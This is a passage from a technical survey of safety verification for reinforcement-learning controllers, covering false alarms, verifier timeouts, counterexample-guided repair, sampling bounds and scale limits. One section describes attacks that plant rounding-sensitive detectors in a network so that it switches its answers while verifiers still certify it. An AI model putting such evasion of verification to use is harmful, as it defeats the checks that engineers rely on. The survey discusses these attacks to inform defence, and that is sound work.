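An 80 per cent chance of a false stop in a 200-step episode corresponds to a false stop in about 0.8 per cent of steps. The method that used an earlier policy performed well at this rate. The results of the other method varied too much between runs to show a clear trend. A false stop does more damage than a wrong penalty because it ends the episode, so the learner sees no later states. These stops were random, so they fell on different states and their effects partly averaged out. A verifier's error would mark the same state as unsafe every time, which would probably do more harm.

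The damage also depends on how the learning algorithm treats a stop. When Pronovost and colleagues treated each stop as the true end of the episode, the success rate fell sharply even without a penalty, because a stopped agent can collect no more reward. They avoided this by still counting the estimated value of the state that would have come next.

In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026), Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues corrupted the safety labels in recorded driving data. They moved the label for the first unsafe step by up to 15 steps, or swapped the "safe" and "unsafe" labels on 20 per cent of the runs. The agents' returns stayed stable, but their violation rates changed, more for some methods than for others. Both kinds of corruption mix false alarms with missed dangers, so the results do not isolate the effect of false alarms. Evidence from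 ordinary rewards suggests that false alarms are the milder error. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019), wrongly marking successes as failures slowed learning, but wrongly marking failures as successes reduced performance sharply.

### Training on false alarms without harm

A false alarm does little damage if the learner uses it only to choose where to practise. VESPA starts episodes in the reported region but keeps the environment's real transitions. On CartPole it adds a penalty of −100 only when the agent enters an unsafe state, so a false alarm wastes only practice time. Ji and Filieri's boxes carry more risk because the agent is penalised during practice for reaching a box, and the boxes may contain up to 5 or 15 per cent of the visited safe states. In Trainify, a false alarm leads to a finer division of the states and another round of training.

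König and colleagues conclude that false alarms did not noticeably harm their fine-tuning, because trees trained on counterexamples gained more proved steps. They did not compare this with training only on regions where a replay had confirmed a failure. That comparison would be useful on CartPole, where many first alarms were false and the average return fell further with counterexample starts than without them.

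## When no counterexample is found

If a learner marks a state as unsafe only when a program returns a counterexample, it treats every other state as safe by default. Whether that label is justified depends on which program searched for a counterexample and why it stopped.

### Silence, timeouts and proofs

A falsifier's failure to find a counterexample doesn't prove that a controller is safe, and test runs can miss a rare failure. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, tested a simulated car controller that had no violation in 1,000 runs. Their verifier then reported a possible violation after three steps. The sampled runs almost never entered some of the regions it flagged. The reported violation could be a rare failure that sampling missed or a result of a loose over-approximation, and neither check was enough to determine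 which.

A timeout does not show whether a property holds, and some programs report that it does without proving it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes one such program, SobolBox, which estimates a network's range of outputs from samples and reports that the property holds if this range contains no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts high-confidence but unsound, because the network may produce outputs outside the estimated range.

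Even a verifier based on a sound method can contain bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for them with 26 networks that fail on 206 inputs planted during training. The training makes these inputs hard to find with the quick attacks that most verifiers try first. Every case in the competition's version has a counterexample, so Kaulen and colleagues treat any "proved" verdict there as a likely bug.

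A correct proof from a complete verifier rules out counterexamples only within the input range, horizon and model it covers, as the cart examples showed. It also covers only the written requirement. If that requirement mentions only the wall, a cart that never hits the wall may still hit a person on the track.

An engineer can sometimes remove the limit on the horizon. Kresse and colleagues check whether all states reachable at the next step already lie among those reachable at the current step. If they do, the agent can never reach a new state, and the proof holds for any number of steps. The cart that stops at (2, 0) and stays there is the simplest case. The other limits are harder to remove. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues list as an open problem whether a guarantee should cover the policy, the policy together with one environment, or a whole set of possible environments.

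### Risky states that a minimal counterexample omits

In a random environment, even a correct counterexample can leave dangerous states unlabeled. In the earlier example with a limit of 0.15, the smallest counterexample contained s₁, which contributed a risk of 0.20. It left out s₂, which contributed only 0.06, although the agent failed from s₂ one time in ten.

Suppose the learner finds another action at s₀ that always leads to s₂. Its total risk falls from 0.26 to 0.10, so the verifier proves that the requirement is met and the learning loop ends. The agent now visits s₂ in every run and fails in a tenth of them, yet no counterexample has included s₂. The proof is correct, since the requirement allows this much risk. But reusing the labels for a task with a limit of 0.05 would be a mistake, because a learner using them would treat s₂ as safe.

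With a limit of 0.08, the first counterexample would again contain only s₁. But after the same change of action, the risk of 0.10 would exceed the limit, and the next check would return s₂. A state missing from one counterexample may therefore appear in a later one, but only if the policy changes so that the state's share of the risk grows large enough.

### Whether repair ends

A loop that alternates between finding counterexamples and repairing the policy produces a proof only if it ends. Boetius and colleagues proved that it ends for linear models if the verifier always returns the most-violating counterexample. Over a set of inputs with flat sides, the worst input for a linear model is always a corner. There are finitely many corners, and once the loop has added one to its list, every later model meets the requirement there, so the loop must end. The same argument covers a single ReLU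 neuron whose inputs form a box.

It breaks down for a full network, where the worst input can lie anywhere inside the box and can move after every repair. Boetius and colleagues give an example with unbounded inputs in which both the counterexamples and the network's parameters grow forever.

Repair that uses arbitrary counterexamples can run forever, even on simple models, as the braking example showed. Still, in tests by Boetius and colleagues, stopping at the first counterexample was usually faster on the larger networks. On two sets of smaller models, stopping early rarely changed the running time by more than 30 seconds.

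As of November 2026, it appears to be still unknown whether repair ends for full networks with bounded inputs, the case that matters for most policies. Boetius and Leue wrote in 2024 that the loop is not guaranteed to end in general, and Kresse and colleagues, citing the 2023 results, note that fine-tuning loses any such guarantee. Kresse and colleagues' own method, ReachECO, is proven to end because it repairs a simpler kind of controller, which divides the states into finitely many cells and picks one action for each.

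When the verifier finds a possible violation, ReachECO tries other actions in the last box before the violation. If none works, it moves back one step and looks for a sequence of actions that stays safe for one step longer. On the cart's trace, every action fails at (1, 3), and no sequence of two actions works from (4, 4). From (8, 4), braking three times keeps the cart off the wall, so ReachECO changes the action there. A solver then picks one action per cell that satisfies all such constraints. If two constraints conflict, ReachECO goes further back.

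ReachECO's search always ends because there are finitely many cells, actions and steps. It returns either a controller proved safe or "unknown". If the search tries every action, it finds a safe controller whenever one exists within the over-approximated model. The experiments tried only a few actions, so an "unknown" there would not show that repair is impossible.

In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for all time. With distances up to 30 metres, this took 163 seconds on average. It took 29 seconds when the program also recorded states from which no action helps, so recording them saves time even within a single repair. It took 3 seconds when Kresse and colleagues supplied the exact set of such states. Repair also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. Fine-tuning for another 200,000 steps with a different method produced no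 controller that passed all the simulated tests, which are a weaker check than proof.

Another way to avoid an endless loop is to write down all the constraints in advance. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) repairs a barrier certificate when an engineer adds a new unsafe region. It places a grid of points over the area around that region and adds a margin to the constraints to cover the gaps between points. If a function changes by at most 2 per metre and the points on a line are 0.1 metres apart, a value of at least 0.1 at every point guarantees a value of at least 0 between them. Changing only the network's last layer turns the repair into one linear program. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so it helps that the grid covers only a small area.

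### Rounding errors in proved networks

Repair tends to leave a network barely meeting its requirement. The braking network from the earlier example passed once its brake score became 7 − d, which ties with the coast score of 2 at 5 metres. A tie passes in exact arithmetic, but a network with thousands of rounded weights might compute a brake score of 1.9999999 and fail.

Most verifiers model arithmetic as exact, but computers round after every operation. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. The reordered sum 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

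*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) uses rounding errors to break proofs for image classifiers. Jia and Rinard darkened an image until a complete verifier could only just prove that no small change to it would alter the network's answer. Then they tried tiny random changes within the range covered by the proof, looking for one that altered the answer when the network ran on a real machine. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same kind of network, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Against the implementation with the largest rounding errors, they succeeded on 25 of the 32 images from one dataset.

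A safety margin, such as requiring braking to score at least 0.01 higher than any other action, makes ordinary rounding errors much less likely to matter. Jia and Rinard warn that the margin is not a guarantee, because someone can build a network that magnifies tiny errors. Exact arithmetic would be slow, and the deployed network would have to use it too. A verifier can instead round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but the result then depends on how the deployed network performs its calculations.

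Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this dependence by planting small detectors in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each detector computes a sum like the one above, whose result depends on the number format or the order of addition, and uses that result to switch the network's answers. Accuracy fell from 98.11 to 0.11 per cent in environments that triggered the switch. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed the number-format detector, including verifiers designed to account for rounding. These verifiers bound the exact result, not the result that a particular machine computes. An ordinary trained policy contains no such detector, so the attack matters mainly when an engineer receives a policy from somebody else.

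Verifiers have only partly solved the problem. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT, an entrant in the 2026 competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier rules let a counterexample miss the input limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it just outside the domain, and both could count as correct. Now the input must meet its limits exactly, and the output must be computed with one fixed software version. If the output violates the requirement only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool gets its points, but the organisers do not penalise a rival that proved the property. These changes make counterexamples more reliable but do not check the arithmetic behind the proofs.

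Jia and Rinard also suggested restricting a network's values to a coarse grid so that rounding cannot change the result. The controllers that ReachECO repairs work this way, since each is a circuit of yes-or-no operations. The repair adds an exact patch, so the policy that runs is the one that was verified. The model of the environment can still contain errors.

### How large the verified systems are

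Verifiers can handle much larger networks when checking one decision than when checking a long run. The table gives the sizes of test problems from 2025 and 2026. The competition sizes are for the problems the organisers set, which not every tool necessarily solved.

| Experiment | Variables | Policy or network | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues, image recognition | 150,000 | 138 million parameters | one decision |
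| Ladner and colleagues, aircraft avoidance | 5 | 13,000 parameters | one decision |
| Ladner and colleagues, control certificates | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | all future steps |
| Set-based training of barrier certificates | 2 to 9 | certificate network, no learned policy | all future time |
| Kresse and colleagues, cruise control | 2 | circuit with finitely many cells | all future steps |
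| VESPA, CartPole | 4 | decision tree | 93 of 200 steps on average |

The image network has so many inputs because each pixel value is an input, but the verifier checks only small changes to a given image. In a control problem, the proof must cover a whole region of states, which the agent may cross in many ways.

Searching for repairs over many steps is just as demanding. With 11 possible actions per step, there are about 285 billion possible sequences of 11 steps. Kresse and colleagues ran into this problem when they extended the cruise-control task to 100 metres, and avoided it by trying only full braking. They name higher-dimensional systems as the most important remaining challenge.

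Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for checks over many steps, so results from different groups are hard to compare. Policies with memory are also harder to verify, because the verifier has to account for the policy's internal state as well as its inputs and may report failures from internal states that no real history could produce.

### Searching after a passed check

When a full proof is out of reach, an engineer can check a smaller model and then search where that model is least reliable. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, built such a method. It groups recorded states into a small graph, estimates the transitions from the records, and uses the probabilistic model checker Storm to check the graph. If Storm finds a violation, it returns a trace. If not, the search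 continues in the simulator:

1. The program picks the recorded states with the highest estimated risk and runs the policy from each.
2. At every step, five networks process the current state and action. If their results are close together, the records probably cover this situation well.
3. In that case, the program changes the state slightly, towards states where the policy's value estimates are least consistent.
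4. If a separate network estimates a high risk of violation, the program records a violation.

Le and colleagues tested the method on two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and on a simulated insulin-dosing task. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. Although Storm had already found violations, Le and colleagues also ran the search with a budget of 100 episodes, and it found 94 violations in Maze and 86 in Navigation2. They then added a shield that switches to a cautious policy when the estimated risk is high. With the shield, Storm found no violations in either navigation task, but the search still found 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2.

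A passed check on an estimated graph is therefore weak evidence of safety, partly because the graph often misrepresents the policy. The graph's action matched the policy's in 83 per cent of state groups in Navigation2, 51 per cent in Maze and 37 per cent in the insulin task. With a simpler way of grouping states, these shares were lower, and Storm found only two violations in Navigation2 and none in the other two tasks.

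Some of the 63 and 57 violations found by the search may be false alarms. Its published procedure counts a violation whenever the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, whether or not an accident follows. It also changes states without testing whether the agent could ever reach the new ones. Replaying each run from a real start state would show which violations are false alarms.

Le and colleagues state a guarantee that the method misses an existing violation with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a group marked as risky. It also assumes that the risk estimates are accurate everywhere and that the five networks reliably recognise unfamiliar situations. The first assumption is the weakest, because the method exists to make up for graphs that omit unsafe runs. The search can reveal failures, but finding none does not show that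 none exist.

### Guarantees from samples

Another approach is to allow for some failures and estimate their probability. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) computed lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation from 1,000 sampled runs, with δ = 0.001 as the permitted chance of error. Their method needs no model of the environment.

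A network compresses camera images of the states into a few numbers. In this space, the program fits a strict boundary and a generous one, and treats states between them as "tentatively unsafe". It then finds start states whose runs pass near these states and continues training the agent from those start states, much as VESPA starts episodes near known failures.

| Task | Limits before further training | After further training | After ordinary further training |
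|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 11% to 41% | 9% to 18% | 20% to 45% |
| CartPole | 21% to 48% | 10% to 15% | 21% to 43% |

The method narrowed the limits on both tasks. The best of the other training methods came close on CartPole, with limits of 10 to 19 per cent. These limits are useful for comparing policies, but even in the best result the policy fails in at least a tenth of runs, which is far too often for a safety-critical system.

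The limits may also be too narrow. They come from a formula that Prashant and Easwaran derive from a theorem on optimisation with random samples:

ε ≥ [ k + m − 1 + √(2(k + m − 1) · ln(1/δ)) ] / N

Here N is the number of runs, k is the number of violations and m is the number of adjustable parameters in the boundary. For 1,000 runs without a violation, m = 2 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives a limit of 0.47 per cent. The theorem itself gives 0.92 per cent for the same numbers, so the formula's limit is lower than the theorem supports.

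Both versions depend on the sampled runs being representative of deployment, so the limits no longer apply if the robot later walks on a different floor. Prashant and Easwaran state this assumption and also assume that all initial states are safe.

Sampling also requires many runs when failures have to be very rare. To be 99.9 per cent confident that a fixed policy fails in fewer than one run in a million, an engineer needs about 6.9 million independent runs without a single failure. The engineer has to start the count again after retraining the policy.
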